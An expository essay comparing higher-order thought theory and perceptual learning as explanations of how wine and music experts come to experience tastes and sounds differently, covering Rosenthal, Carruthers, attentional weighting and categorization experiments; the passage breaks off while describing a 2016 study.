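# Perceptual learning and higher-order thought as explanations of expert experience

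## What experts report and what has to be explained

Perceptual learning is a lasting change in perception that results from practice or experience. According to higher-order thought theory, whose main proponent is the philosopher David Rosenthal, a mental state is conscious when the person in that state has a thought, usually an unnoticed one, that they are in it. Much laboratory work on perceptual learning measures performance without addressing consciousness, and most arguments about higher-order thoughts do not concern training. But wine tasters and musicians often report that wine tastes different, or an orchestra sounds different, after training, and each body of work yields an explanation of why.

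Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, cite several studies in which wine experts outperform novices at discriminating odours, so a trained taster is better placed than a novice to tell similar wines apart. In *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal* (2016), wine experts agreed more than novices did about the smell and flavour of wine, and more often named a specific source for a flavour, though they had no such advantage with everyday smells. According to *An fMRI study on the influence of sommeliers' expertise*, experts can write descriptions from which they or other experts later pick out the right samples, and novices cannot. Experts are also more likely to recognize an odour they have smelled before.

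Some experts also report that wine tastes different to them than it did when they were novices. In *More on the Benefits of Wine Knowledge* (2012), a blogger at Food and Wine Aesthetics says that what he or she lacked as a novice was not just vocabulary: "I wasn't experiencing the flavor notes at all until I gained more knowledge." Experimenters can score discrimination, naming and memory as right or wrong, but they can't score this claim in the same way. It also relies on comparing a present taste with the memory of one from months or years before.

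A drinker can also have some of these abilities without the others. Goode, in *Philosophy and wine*, reports a 2004 talk in London at which the philosopher Kent Bach distinguished sensing a component of a wine from noticing it, recognizing it and identifying it. Someone might notice a faint sweetish note in the Cabernet and recognize it from last week's bottle, but be unable to identify it as vanilla. Bach raised the possibility that novices sense and notice what experts do and fail only at recognizing it. The way drinkers are tested also matters. Commenting on the blog post, the philosopher Jonathan Cohen suggested that when a drinker compares two glasses side by side, the grape flavour they share becomes less noticeable and the vanilla in one of them stands out. A novice who cannot find the vanilla in a single glass may therefore still be able to tell the two glasses apart.

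### Sensory states and their qualities

A first-order state is a mental state about the world, not about another mental state. Tasting a wine's acidity and seeing its colour are both first-order states. The thought that one is tasting something acidic is not, because it is about the tasting.

Rosenthal uses the term "mental qualities" for the properties of first-order perceptual states by which one discriminates perceptible properties, such as shades or odours. On his view, seeing a ripe tomato has some property that distinguishes it from seeing a green one, though the seeing is not itself red in the way the tomato is. In *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, Byrne argues that there are no such properties and defends a first-order theory of consciousness, on which a perception can be conscious without any representation of that perception. If Byrne is right, one can still say that training lets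 a taster perceive finer differences in the wine, but not that it refines a set of inner qualities.

Rosenthal identifies mental qualities from behaviour, starting with just noticeable differences. A just noticeable difference is the smallest difference between two stimuli that a perceiver can reliably detect, such as the least extra sugar that lets a drinker pick out the sweeter of two glasses of water. An experimenter who collects these differences across a range of stimuli can map them, adding a dimension whenever the pattern of neighbours does not fit into the existing ones. The map for colour has three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness), with red closer to orange than to blue. Smell needs more dimensions, and the estimates Bach cited in the London talk ranged from 7 to 18. A perceiver can tell two stimuli apart only by being in a different state for each, so the map of discriminable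 stimuli should also serve as a map of the mental qualities. Such a map is called a quality space, and it places each quality by how similar it is to the others and how well perceivers can discriminate it from them.

The map depends on what the perceiver can distinguish, not on the chemistry or physics of the stimulus. Two mixtures of wavelengths that nobody can tell apart occupy one point on it. Two wines that a novice cannot distinguish under any test also share a point, which splits if the drinker learns to tell them apart through practice. Young and colleagues accept this consequence and hold that perceptual learning gives a person a finer space of mental qualities. Their view matters here because Rosenthal is one of them.

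What it is like to have an experience is how that experience seems to the person having it, such as how a pear tastes to the person eating it. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2023) distinguishes this from the experience's mental quality. Mental qualities, on Rosenthal's account, depend on discrimination, and people discriminate a good deal without awareness. In experiments that Rosenthal cites, subjects guessed the colours of masked stimuli with over 80 per cent accuracy while reporting that they had not seen them. Rosenthal thinks what it is like depends instead on how people are aware of their own states, and that awareness can be coarser than the states are. So a drinker could have different mental qualities when tasting two wines, even though the wines seem exactly alike. Philosophers who think mental qualities are conscious by nature will reject that description, and will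 therefore also reject one of the main explanations of what a wine course does.

### Concepts of the wine and concepts of one's own taste

A concept is a component of thought that one can combine with others and use in inference. Having a concept takes more than the ability to respond differently to different things. A drinker who pushes away every glass of wine spoiled by a bad cork has that ability, but one who has the concept *corked* can also think that this bottle is corked though the last one was not, and infer that another bottle from the same case may be sound.

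Concepts need not have verbal labels. In the comments under the Food and Wine Aesthetics post, Bach mentions recognitional concepts, which amount to the thought "another one of those". Someone might have such a concept for a face they often see on the train. The blogger doubted that these were really concepts, and Bach did not insist on the word. But the distinction between labelled and unlabelled concepts affects how one reads the evidence, since a study showing that experts' verbal labels do little for their sense of smell would not show the same of unlabelled concepts.

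People can apply concepts to the world, as in "This is a Pinot," or to their own states, as in "I am having this taste." Only the second kind of thought, that one is oneself in a certain mental state, is a higher-order thought, and training supports Rosenthal's theory only if it changes such thoughts. Rosenthal cites wine courses as cases in which new concepts transform experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* contains the obvious objection that the concepts students learn, such as *oaky* and *tanniny*, are concepts of qualities in the wine. Likewise, *oboe* is a concept of a type of sound, not of anyone's hearing of it.

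The objection has force, but vocabulary alone cannot settle the matter. Rosenthal points out that people ordinarily describe their experiences in terms of what causes them. They say that a taste is like vanilla, or like the wine they had on Tuesday. The word "oaky" can therefore express a thought about the wine or a thought about tasting it, and hearing a student use the word does not reveal which thought the student had. The higher-order account needs evidence that students learn to apply such words to their own experiences, and that doing so contributes something that applying them to the wine could not.

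### What counts as perceptual learning

The psychologist Eleanor Gibson gave the standard definition of perceptual learning in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) divides it into three conditions. First, the change has to last. A person who watches a waterfall for a minute and then looks at the nearby rocks sees them drift, but this does not qualify because the effect fades within about half a minute. Second, the change has to be in perception. Third, it has to come from practice or experience, which excludes changes caused by laser eye surgery or brain lesions, even if they are permanent.

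The entry's first example comes from William James's *Principles of Psychology* (1890). In a discussion of professional buyers and testers of goods, James mentions a man who can tell by taste whether a glass of old Madeira came from the upper or lower half of the bottle. This is a case of perceptual learning if the ability lasts, the man acquired it by drinking Madeira, and the change was in his perception.

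The condition about perception matters most and is the hardest to check. Someone who has merely read that the lower half of an old bottle tastes stronger may believe it, but the belief will not help them tell which of two unmarked glasses came from that half. Their beliefs have changed without a change in perception, much as a concertgoer may learn that a movement is a scherzo and hear it just as before. Liking can also change without perception, as when someone discovers that connoisseurs prize the last glass and comes to enjoy it more, though it tastes the same to them as before.

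In real drinkers, liking and perception are harder to separate. *How we learn to like* (Hong, 2025), a review of research on repeated exposure to foods, describes work in which frequent coffee drinkers were less sensitive than occasional ones to astringent and earthy notes. If people come to like coffee partly because they taste its harsher notes less, then a change in perception partly explains the change in liking. A taster who says "I used to find this wine thin and now I love it" might be reporting either change, or both.

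Researchers also disagree about what makes a change perceptual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perceptual learning, some psychologists characterize perceptual learning by task performance, such as greater sensitivity to a difference. The philosophers Kevin Connolly and Adrienne Prettyman also require a change in what perceiving is like. James's man meets the performance standard once he reliably picks the right glass, but for Connolly and Prettyman the two halves must also now taste different to him. Most experiments measure performance, so they test the weaker standard directly but provide only indirect evidence about what the tasters themselves report.

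James also thought that names help such skills develop. He held that a drinker learns to tell claret from burgundy because each flavour gathers its own associations, such as a dinner, a host's table and, above all, a name. The names differ far more than the flavours do, and so help the drinker distinguish them. James anticipated the objection that naming two flavours merely fixes a difference one could already feel, and replied with an example. Some freshly fallen snow had looked odd to him, and the oddness seemed to grow more distinct once he thought of the word "micaceous". But he admitted that it was difficult to prove that naming is ever essential to feeling a difference. More than a century later, much of the disagreement is still about whether it is.

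### Three explanations

On the higher-order account, training gives the taster new concepts for their own taste states. Thoughts that use these concepts represent the states in finer detail, so the wine tastes different even if the states themselves have not changed.

On the perceptual learning account, practice changes the taste states themselves. It can change how much attention the taster gives each dimension of the wine (attentional weighting), let the taster distinguish flavours they previously could not (differentiation), or join parts into a single perceived unit (unitization). The wine tastes different because the taster now perceives it differently, whether or not they also learned new concepts.

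A third possibility is that the wine tastes the same to both drinkers, but the expert judges and describes it better and mistakes this improvement for a change in how the wine tastes.

The higher-order and perceptual learning accounts can both be true of the same person. Young and colleagues hold that exposure refines mental qualities and that new terms can help novices become aware of qualities they already had. An ordinary wine course provides both vocabulary and repeated tasting, so it is a poor way to test their effects separately. Bach draws a related distinction in the exchange at Food and Wine Aesthetics, arguing that tasting experience improves a person's ability to notice qualities, while facts about producers and vintages are mostly incidental to it.

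The judgment-only explanation has had serious support. The review *The impact of expertise in olfaction* reports the suggestion that experts and novices have similar perceptual representations of wine but describe them differently, experts in analytical terms and novices in holistic ones. Bach adds that we have to separate what people taste from what they think they taste, since knowing the price or the producer notoriously affects the latter. Better discrimination does not by itself refute the explanation, because an expert might draw better conclusions from the same sensory signal a novice receives.

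Connolly at first found the judgment-only view more likely but later gave it up, for reasons set out in The Brains Blog's *Do Experts Really Perceive the World Differently from Non-Experts?* One reason is that writers in very different times and places have described the change as sensory. The fourteenth-century Hindu philosopher Vedānta Deśika, for example, wrote of learning to see two similar colours of a gemstone as distinct. This is weak evidence against the judgment-only view, which predicts the same reports. Connolly's better reason is a study by Furmanski, Schluppeck and Engel (2004), who trained people to detect faint patterns at a 45-degree orientation and scanned their brains before and after. Activity in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, rose after training, but only for the trained orientation. One would not expect this change if the trainees had merely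 become quicker at drawing inferences.

Brain scans of this sort are slow, so a response in early visual cortex can reflect signals returning from later stages. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on perceptual learning cites work that found changes in processing within 170 milliseconds of a stimulus, which leaves little time for deliberate inference. Connolly concedes that neural evidence does not tell us about experience and relies on introspective reports for that. Nearly all of this evidence comes from vision. The wine research reviewed in *An fMRI study on the influence of sommeliers' expertise* remains divided. Some researchers call the expertise more cognitive than perceptual, while others trace it to sensory memory for odours.

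## The higher-order account: new concepts, new conscious qualities

Rosenthal explains conscious tasting with two separate theories. Quality-space theory identifies a person's mental qualities by what that person can discriminate. Higher-order thought theory explains when one of those qualities is conscious and what it is like to have it. A diner deep in conversation may sip a wine and be in a taste state with all its usual qualities. But if the diner has no thought of tasting anything, according to higher-order thought theory there is nothing it is like for them to taste the wine.

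The theory starts from the transitivity principle, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if the person in it is somehow aware of being in it. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, point out that nobody would call a pain conscious if the person were wholly unaware of being in pain. They argue that this awareness takes the form of a thought, which is usually not conscious itself. If it always had to be conscious, it would need a further thought about it, and so on without end.

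Only some thoughts about one's own states make those states conscious. Berger and Brown write in *Rosenthal's Representationalism* that the thought must assert that one is now in the state, so wondering whether one tastes vanilla is not enough. The awareness must also seem direct. Someone who learns from a trusted friend that they are jealous may believe it without the jealousy becoming conscious. The same goes for a student who infers from "notes of vanilla" on a label that they must be tasting vanilla. The theory therefore does not predict that reading a glossary will change what the student consciously tastes. The student has to practise until the thought comes without any inference that they notice.

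On this account, what a state is like depends on how the higher-order thought describes it. Berger and Brown explain that "I see red" and "I see crimson" produce different visual experiences when they occur as higher-order thoughts. Mental qualities cannot describe a state in this way, because they are not concepts. They do not combine into thoughts, and nothing follows from them. The mental quality of red does not imply "not green", although the thought that something is red all over does. Some mental qualities must also be inborn, since people probably learn their concepts by using those qualities to find their way around the world. A drinker could therefore have a certain taste quality for years before acquiring any concept of it.

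### The argument from wine and music

Critics of the theory ask how merely thinking that one is in a state could give that state a feel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on higher-order theories, Rosenthal answers with examples from wine and music. In the wine example, a student's new concepts, such as *dry* and *heavy*, enter the student's higher-order thoughts and change how the wine tastes. Similarly, a student of classical music may come to distinguish the oboes from the clarinets for the first time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* cites pages 187–188 of Rosenthal's *Consciousness and Mind* (2005) for the wine example.

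The philosopher Paul Churchland had already argued that learning a theory can refine introspection. In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985), he imagined people who had absorbed a mature neuroscience and used its concepts to report on their own minds. They might report dopamine levels in the limbic system or the firing rate of neurons in some pathway. Churchland expected "a quantum leap in self-apprehension". The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, in *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection*, was willing to grant that people might learn to make such reports in something like an introspective way.

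Churchland's example avoids one difficulty with Rosenthal's, which is that *oaky* might be a concept of the wine rather than of the experience. *Dopamine level in my limbic system* is clearly a concept of a brain state. However, the example describes a future science, and being able to report more about a state need not change what it is like to be in it. Mandik (2006), in *The Introspectibility of Brain States as Such*, also notes that Churchland's claim conflicts with a popular view of introspection. On that view, a person who introspects while looking at a blue square finds only the blueness and squareness of the square. If that is right, people could not learn to introspect their brain states, and a wine student who attended closely to their own tasting would notice only more features of the wine.

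Rosenthal's argument has four steps:

1. Learning new concepts changes what it is like to taste the wine.
2. The student's sensory states stay the same.
3. So what has changed is how the student is aware of those states.
4. So higher-order thoughts fix what it is like.

### Whether concepts change the taste

The evidence that new concepts change conscious experience consists of students' reports. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, calls sincere verbal report the gold standard for what an experience is like. He argues that introspection can be wrong about which state a person is in, but not about how things appear to that person. On this view, a student can't be wrong about how the wine tastes to them now, but they may misremember how it tasted before the course or mistake a change in vocabulary for a change in taste.

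Rosenthal can reply that this last worry depends on too sharp a distinction between how a wine tastes to someone and how they think it tastes to them. On his theory, if a student spontaneously thinks "I am having an oaky taste", the wine tastes oaky to them. The judgment-only explanation would apply only where the student's new judgments are about the wine and not about tasting it.

Psychologists distinguish between sensing a stimulus better and being readier to say that one senses it. Rosenthal denies that this distinction matters for consciousness. He holds that when people adopt a more liberal standard for reporting what they perceive, more of their perceptions become conscious. On his view, a course that only made students readier to say sincerely that they taste vanilla would make more of their vanilla tastes conscious. Many psychologists would attribute the extra reports to response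 bias, so reports alone will not persuade anyone who doubts that concepts change the taste.

### Whether the sensory states stay the same

Perceptual learning theorists deny that the sensory states stay the same, and Rosenthal's account of mental qualities makes it hard to assume that they do. He expects a person's repertoire of mental qualities to vary somewhat over time, because the ability to discriminate varies. Berger and Brown add that learning may adjust a person's quality space. A wine course could therefore change a person's mental qualities, though neither point shows that it does.

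The music example is especially awkward for Rosenthal. On quality-space theory, a student who distinguishes oboes from clarinets for the first time must have a new difference in mental qualities. To maintain that the music course left sensory states unchanged, Rosenthal has to say that the student's hearing already registered the difference and that the student was only unaware of it. He can say this because he holds that awareness can be coarser than discrimination. But then untrained listeners should score above chance when they guess which of two notes came from the oboe they have just heard, even if they insist that the notes sound alike. If they score at chance on every such test, their sensory states did not differ in the relevant way, and the music course changed those states.

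If a student's just noticeable differences are the same before and after a course, the student's repertoire of mental qualities has not changed. That repertoire is the range of qualities the student is able to have, however, and the same sip can still produce different qualities within it. In an example Rosenthal gives from vision, people who look at a grey picture of a banana tend to see it as slightly yellow, and he accepts that the mental quality itself is then yellow. Their knowledge of bananas has changed the sensory state without changing which colours they can tell apart. A taster who has learned that oak and vanilla go together might likewise have a stronger vanilla quality when tasting an oaked wine. Rosenthal also allows that attention can make a mental quality more or less precise, so a student who now attends to tannin may be in a different taste state even if their thresholds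 have not changed.

Concepts of the world may do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives the example of the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal. A person who at first sees only curved lines may then see a rabbit, with a front and a back. The person has applied the concept *rabbit*, which is a concept of an animal, and the drawing now looks different. If *oaky* works in the same way, a new concept can change the taste by reorganizing the first-order state, without any thought about tasting.

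### From a change in awareness to a theory of consciousness

Even if the sensory states stay the same, higher-order awareness need not have changed, because a first-order theorist has another explanation. The philosopher Michael Tye holds that a perceptual state is conscious partly because it is "poised", meaning that it stands ready to affect beliefs and desires directly, as hunger leads directly to the desire to eat. A course could leave a taste state as it was but connect it to new beliefs about the wine, such as that it spent a year in oak. If the wine also tasted different, a first-order theorist could try to explain this by the state's new role in the student's thinking, without mentioning the student's awareness of tasting.

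A change in awareness also does not by itself show that higher-order thoughts fix what an experience is like. Even if new concepts for one's own states alter an experience, something else might produce the experience. A defender could reply by imagining the student's concepts removed one at a time. Without the concept of an oaky taste, the experience becomes less specific. Without the concept of a woody taste, it becomes less specific again. Without any concept of taste, there should be nothing it is like to taste the wine. But each earlier removal only makes the experience vaguer, and a critic can hold that the last one leaves a very vague experience rather than none.

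Rosenthal also cites evidence from outside wine and music that awareness can diverge from the sensory state. In an experiment, John Grimes changed pictures during viewers' eye movements, when almost nothing from the retina reaches the visual cortex. In one case, 18 per cent of viewers failed to notice that a prominent object had turned from green to red. Their visual systems were receiving red after the eye movement, but Rosenthal argues that they were still aware of themselves as seeing green. In a later replication, some viewers who missed the change reported that they were still seeing the original item. These experiments are better evidence than the wine course because the experimenter controls what reaches the eye, though a critic may still suspect that the viewers in the replication were reporting what they remembered. In Grimes's experiment, the sensory state also changes while awareness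 stays the same, which is the reverse of what Rosenthal says about wine.

On Rosenthal's view, if awareness and the sensory state conflict, the higher-order thought determines what the experience is like, but the mental quality still influences behaviour. A person with a red quality and a thought of seeing green would report green but react faster to red things. The philosopher Rocco Gennaro, who also defends a higher-order theory, disagrees. He requires at least a partial match between the concepts in the thought and the sensory state, and thinks that a complete mismatch produces no conscious experience.

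This disagreement matters for wine because tasters are suggestible. A confident teacher might lead a student to think, sincerely and without noticing any inference, that he is tasting vanilla when nothing in the student's taste state corresponds to it. On Rosenthal's view, the wine would taste of vanilla to the student, but on Gennaro's it would not, because no taste state matches the thought. A perceptual learning theorist might instead say that the student's expectation has produced a faint taste of vanilla. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry raises this possibility about Rosenthal's case of dental patients who feel pain from the drill even though the nerves in the tooth are dead. Fear may lead the patients to think mistakenly that they are in pain, but it may also cause a real first-order pain.

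### Experience finer than concepts

Another objection is that experience is more detailed than our concepts. People can distinguish far more shades of red than they have concepts for. If the concepts in a higher-order thought determine what an experience is like, shades that fall under the same concept should look the same, but they don't. The philosopher William Lycan once argued on these grounds that people are aware of their experiences through something more like perception than thought. The objection also applies to wine, since two Rieslings can taste different to someone whose most specific concept for either taste is *dry white*.

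Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that the objection underestimates how much people can conceptualize. With comparative concepts such as "lighter than" and "darker than", a person can represent a vast range of colours without a separate concept for each. For example, someone with no concept of any particular grey can use "lighter than" alone to describe each of five grey cards differently, with one lighter than all the others, the next lighter than all but one, and so on down to the darkest. People can also apply such concepts to their own states, which lets them be aware of each mental quality by its position relative to others. Quality-space theory identifies mental qualities in the same way.

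Rosenthal offers some evidence that awareness works by comparison. People often cannot consciously distinguish two very similar hues when they see one after the other, but do so easily when they see both at once. If awareness represented each hue separately, he argues, seeing them together should not help so much. The result fits his account, but a simpler explanation is that a person who sees the hues in succession has to compare the second with a memory of the first, and the memory may have lost the detail that distinguished them.

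Other replies to the objection would undermine the argument from wine. A higher-order thought might represent a taste simply as *this taste*, or it might contain the taste itself. The philosopher Vincent Picciuto has proposed something like the second idea, in which a higher-order concept "quotes" the perceptual state, much as quotation marks enclose a word. Awareness would then be exactly as detailed as the state. But a novice can already think *this taste* or quote it. A course that taught only new concepts would therefore add no detail, and Rosenthal could not use it to show that new concepts transform experience.

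### What the taster acquires

Comparative concepts raise a similar difficulty, because novices already know what it is for one taste to be sweeter or stronger than another, or more like a third. If these concepts can represent the full range of tastes, the novice's awareness should already be as fine as the expert's. Otherwise, the reply to the fineness objection fails for taste. A defender of the higher-order account must therefore explain what the student lacks at the start of the course.

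The student may lack comparative concepts for particular dimensions. A novice may think that one red is "stronger" than another without separating tannin from alcohol or acidity. Flavour and smell vary in many ways at once, so a general idea of strength or likeness leaves much undescribed. A student who learns the concept *more tannic than* can rank wines that previously seemed merely different. This answer is reasonable, but the earlier objection about *oaky* applies again. *More tannic than* seems to be a concept for comparing wines. Applying it may require the student to perceive tannin separately from acidity, and learning to do that would be perceptual learning.

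A better answer is that training supplies remembered standards of comparison. Rosenthal observes that people describe their experiences by comparing them with their responses to things now present or with the responses they would have to familiar objects. A novice with a single glass may understand "more tannic than" but have little to compare the wine with. An expert can compare it with a remembered Barolo, a heavily oaked Chardonnay, or last year's bottle from the same vineyard.

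The idea can be tested by comparing how well experts and novices describe a wine's taste when everyone has a single glass, and when novices also have reference wines to taste alongside it. If experts are ahead because they remember standards, their advantage should shrink when novices have the reference wines. If the experts' taste states are finer, much of the advantage should remain, because novices would still be unable to tell certain wines apart. Experimenters would have to choose reference wines that give novices the comparisons experts rely on.

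Remembered standards also bring the two accounts closer together. A student acquires a memory of Barolo by drinking it, probably many times, rather than from a definition, and perceptual learning theorists would expect the same exposure to change how the student perceives the next glass. The memory could then work in three ways. It might enter a thought about the student's own taste experience, such as "this taste is sharper than the one I had then", or a thought about the wine, such as "this is sharper than that Barolo was". Or it might affect the taste state before the student thinks anything. The higher-order account requires the first, but evidence that experts remember odours well is compatible with all three.

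### Carruthers's dispositional version

The philosopher Peter Carruthers once defended a version of the theory on which the higher-order thoughts need not occur. On this view, a perceptual state is conscious if it enters a special short-term memory store whose contents are available to cause higher-order thoughts about themselves. Carruthers wanted to avoid positing an implausible amount of mental activity. Someone looking down on a city from a tower seems to see trees, roads, cars and people all at once. If each conscious detail needed its own thought, or if a few thoughts had to contain them all, the brain would have to represent each detail twice.

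Carruthers explained the feel of experience by a theory of content called consumer semantics, which holds that what a state represents depends partly on what the systems that use it are prepared to do with it, such as which inferences they will draw. Carruthers argued that when a perception of green is available to the system humans have for thinking about minds, the perception comes to represent both green and an experience of green. To show how a change in use can change content, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes a device for blind people that turns a camera's picture into patterns of touch on the back or tongue. At first users feel only tickling, but after some time controlling the camera themselves, they report that objects seem to be moving towards them. The stimulation is of the same kind throughout, but the systems that plan and control action have learned to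 interpret it differently.

On Carruthers's dispositional version, a course could change how a wine tastes by changing what the student is ready to think, even if no new thought occurs at a given sip. Suppose an expert drinks a familiar claret while arguing about politics, and their only higher-order thought is that they are tasting wine. On Rosenthal's version, the claret should taste to them as it would to a novice who had the same thought. On Carruthers's version, it can still taste like claret, because the taste remains available to the expert's finer concepts. The dispositional version therefore makes the effects of training more stable, which is closer to what one would expect from perceptual learning.

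It also contradicts, or at least complicates, the claim that the student's sensory states stay the same. The signals from the tongue and nose may not change, but what the taste state represents does, because other systems now use it differently. Those systems need not include the one for thinking about minds. In the camera example, the systems that changed dealt with objects and actions. A wine student who becomes ready to infer "this was aged in oak" has likewise changed how they use the taste to think about the wine. Consumer semantics would therefore explain the new taste without any new concept of the student's own experience.

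Rosenthal rejects the dispositional version because being disposed to have a thought about something makes one "only potentially conscious of it". Weisberg and Rosenthal add that people are disposed to become aware of many states that are not conscious at the time. Most readers could feel their left foot now if they tried, though few were aware of it a moment ago. They also question whether experience is as detailed as Carruthers's argument requires, since people overestimate how much they see at once and may be aware of trees at the edge of their vision only as a group. Carruthers has since abandoned higher-order theories and in 2017 defended a first-order one, though he still preferred his old version to Rosenthal's.

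### Teaching a concept without improving discrimination

An experiment could separate the effect of concepts from that of repeated tasting by having two groups taste the same wines the same number of times and teaching only one group a new concept, such as *tannic*. Before and after the training, both groups would try to pick the odd glass out of three, even when they thought all three tasted the same.

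The higher-order account predicts that the wine would nevertheless taste different to the group that learned the concept. Two wines that had seemed alike to these students might now seem different, even though the students had picked the odd glass above chance from the start. Rosenthal's version even allows a student to experience a difference between two glasses from the same bottle, if the student's thoughts represent the two tastes differently. Such a student would still do no better than chance at picking the odd glass.

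If perceptual learning only meant learning to tell more wines apart, the perceptual account would predict no change in taste. But the concept might also direct students' attention to tannin, which could change their taste states without improving their scores. The experimenters would so need a separate measure of how much each group relied on tannin when comparing wines. On the judgment-only explanation, the students who learned the concept would describe the wines differently, but the wines would taste the same as before. To reduce the influence of new words, the experimenters could ask students how similar two tastes seemed rather than ask for descriptions.

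If these ratings did not change either, a defender could say that the students had learned the word but had not practised enough to have the thought "I am having a tannic taste" without conscious inference. The theory does require the thought to arise without such inference, so the excuse would be legitimate, but it could also explain away any failure. Defenders would have to specify before the experiment how much practice is enough, and how to tell that a student has reached that point without relying on the student's report that the wine tastes different.

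## Attentional weighting: learning what to attend to

A student who learns the concept *tannic* may begin to attend to tannin. A teacher can draw the student's attention to it for a single sip by saying "Notice how dry your gums feel." Attentional weighting is a lasting version of this shift. Tannin continues to have more influence on how the student perceives wine, and other features may have less, even when nobody has mentioned tannin.

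A shift of attention counts as perceptual learning only if it lasts. Goldstone (1998), in *Perceptual Learning*, observes that psychologists tend to describe briefer changes as attention or strategy. Brief changes can still affect early sensory processing. In *Categorization dynamically alters representations in human visual cortex* (2023), people sorted unfamiliar shapes by several rules while in a brain scanner. Responses in visual cortex became more distinct for shapes on opposite sides of the current rule's boundary. A change in visual cortex during sorting is therefore not enough to show that anything lasting has happened.

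A lasting shift in attention should persist even when it is unhelpful. Goldstone's review describes experiments in which people practised searching for a particular letter and then had to ignore it, but the letter still captured their attention. People also respond more slowly to a target that they previously had to ignore, and this effect can last for two weeks or more. Similarly, someone who has trained to detect spoiled wine may be unable to stop noticing slight faults at dinner, even when they would rather enjoy the wine.

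### Weights and similarity

Robert Nosofsky's 1986 model of categorization makes the idea precise. Each stimulus has a position on each of several dimensions, such as tannin and sweetness, and the similarity of two stimuli depends on how far apart they are and how much each dimension counts:

similarity = exp(−c × sum of (weight × difference on each dimension))

The weights add up to 1. The number c is the perceiver's overall sensitivity, and the larger it is, the faster similarity falls as differences grow. Two identical stimuli have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. (The weights here are amounts of attention, not the connection weights of an artificial neural network, though retraining a network can also change which features it relies on.)

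Suppose that tannin and sweetness are the only dimensions, that a novice gives each a weight of 0.5, and that c = 1. Two wines that differ by 1 in tannin and not at all in sweetness have a similarity of exp(−0.5), or 0.61. If a course raises the weight on tannin to 0.9, their similarity falls to 0.41, so they seem less alike. The weight on sweetness falls to 0.1, so the similarity of two wines that differ by 1 only in sweetness rises from 0.61 to 0.90.

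| | c | Weight on tannin | Similarity of wines differing in tannin | Similarity of wines differing in sweetness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Attention moves to tannin | 1 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Attention moves and overall sensitivity rises | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

If weighting is at work, then, a student who learns to attend to tannin should get worse at picking out the sweeter of two glasses, and experimenters can test for this. The higher-order account gives no reason to expect this decline. A new concept might make a student aware of tannic tastes in finer detail, but on Rosenthal's theory the ability to discriminate sweetness depends on mental qualities, which the concept is supposed to leave unchanged.

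Shifting weight to one dimension is certain to worsen discrimination on the other only if c stays the same. In the last row of the table, c has risen to 1.5 and the weight on tannin to two-thirds, so the student discriminates tannin better and sweetness no worse. A loss on the neglected dimension is therefore good evidence for weighting. If there is no loss, attention may still have shifted while overall sensitivity rose, and that rise would be closer to differentiation.

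### Sorting squares, cells and Greebles

Goldstone (1994), in *Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination*, tested whether learning to sort objects changes how well people discriminate them. Goldstone and Hendrickson (2009), in *Categorical perception*, describe the best-known version, which used 16 squares that combined four sizes with four levels of brightness. Some participants learned to sort the squares into two categories by size, and others by brightness. Everyone then judged whether pairs of squares were exactly the same. When the squares in a pair differed, they were one step apart in either size or brightness.

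Goldstone measured sensitivity (d′), the distance between the average internal responses to two stimuli divided by the spread of those responses. This measure separates how well someone can tell two squares apart from how ready they are to answer "different". Participants who had sorted the squares by one dimension discriminated better along that dimension than people who had sorted by the other dimension or had no training. The improvement was greatest for pairs with one square from each category.

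Nosofsky's weights do not predict that peak, since a larger weight stretches the whole dimension evenly. One possible explanation is that participants silently named the squares and answered "different" when the names differed. Some evidence suggests that naming can work like this with colours. In an experiment that Goldstone and Hendrickson describe, English and Russian speakers were faster to discriminate two colours if their language put the colours in different categories. The advantage disappeared when they did a verbal task at the same time, but not when they did a spatial one. Naming cannot explain all of Goldstone's result, however, because sensitivity rose along the whole of the trained dimension, even for pairs of squares in the same category, which had the same name.

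There was weaker evidence that people become less sensitive to differences on a dimension they have learned to ignore. Across four experiments, Goldstone found one case of this loss, and it involved "separable" dimensions, which people can easily attend to separately, such as size and brightness. Goldstone found no comparable loss with "integral" dimensions, which people tend to perceive together, such as the saturation and brightness of a colour. One of the four experiments, described in *REFRESH*, used 16 colours that varied in saturation and brightness, and showed each of them 20 times during training.

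Folstein, Palmeri and Gauthier (2014), in *Perceptual advantage for category-relevant perceptual dimensions*, looked for these effects with more complicated objects. They used Greebles, invented objects that no participant has a name for, and varied their shape and the angle at which they swept from side to side. Twenty-two people took a discrimination test, learned over two days to sort the Greebles by either shape or motion, and then retook the test. The test used different Greebles from the training, so participants could not succeed just by remembering individual examples.

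Sensitivity improved on the dimension that participants had sorted by and did not reliably change on the other. It improved as much within categories as across the boundary between them, as would be expected if the weight of the whole dimension had changed, but not if participants had relied on silent naming. The experiment was small, and the improvement was not statistically significant in either the shape group or the motion group alone.

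Folstein and colleagues calculated that 17 participants would be enough for a good chance of detecting a loss as large as the one Goldstone found for brightness. But their experiment had no untrained group. Participants took the same kind of test twice, and practice may have improved their performance on both dimensions, which could have hidden a loss on the dimension they had learned to ignore.

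An untrained group removes this problem. In *The Effects of Categorization on Perceptual Judgment are Robust* (2016), De Leeuw, Andrews and colleagues recruited more than 500 people online and showed them drawings of cell-like objects that varied in shape and tail length. Some people learned which were "Tigs" and which were "Beps", while others had no training. Each person then did one of three tasks: rating how similar two cells were, judging whether two cells were the same, or picking which of two cells matched one they had just seen.

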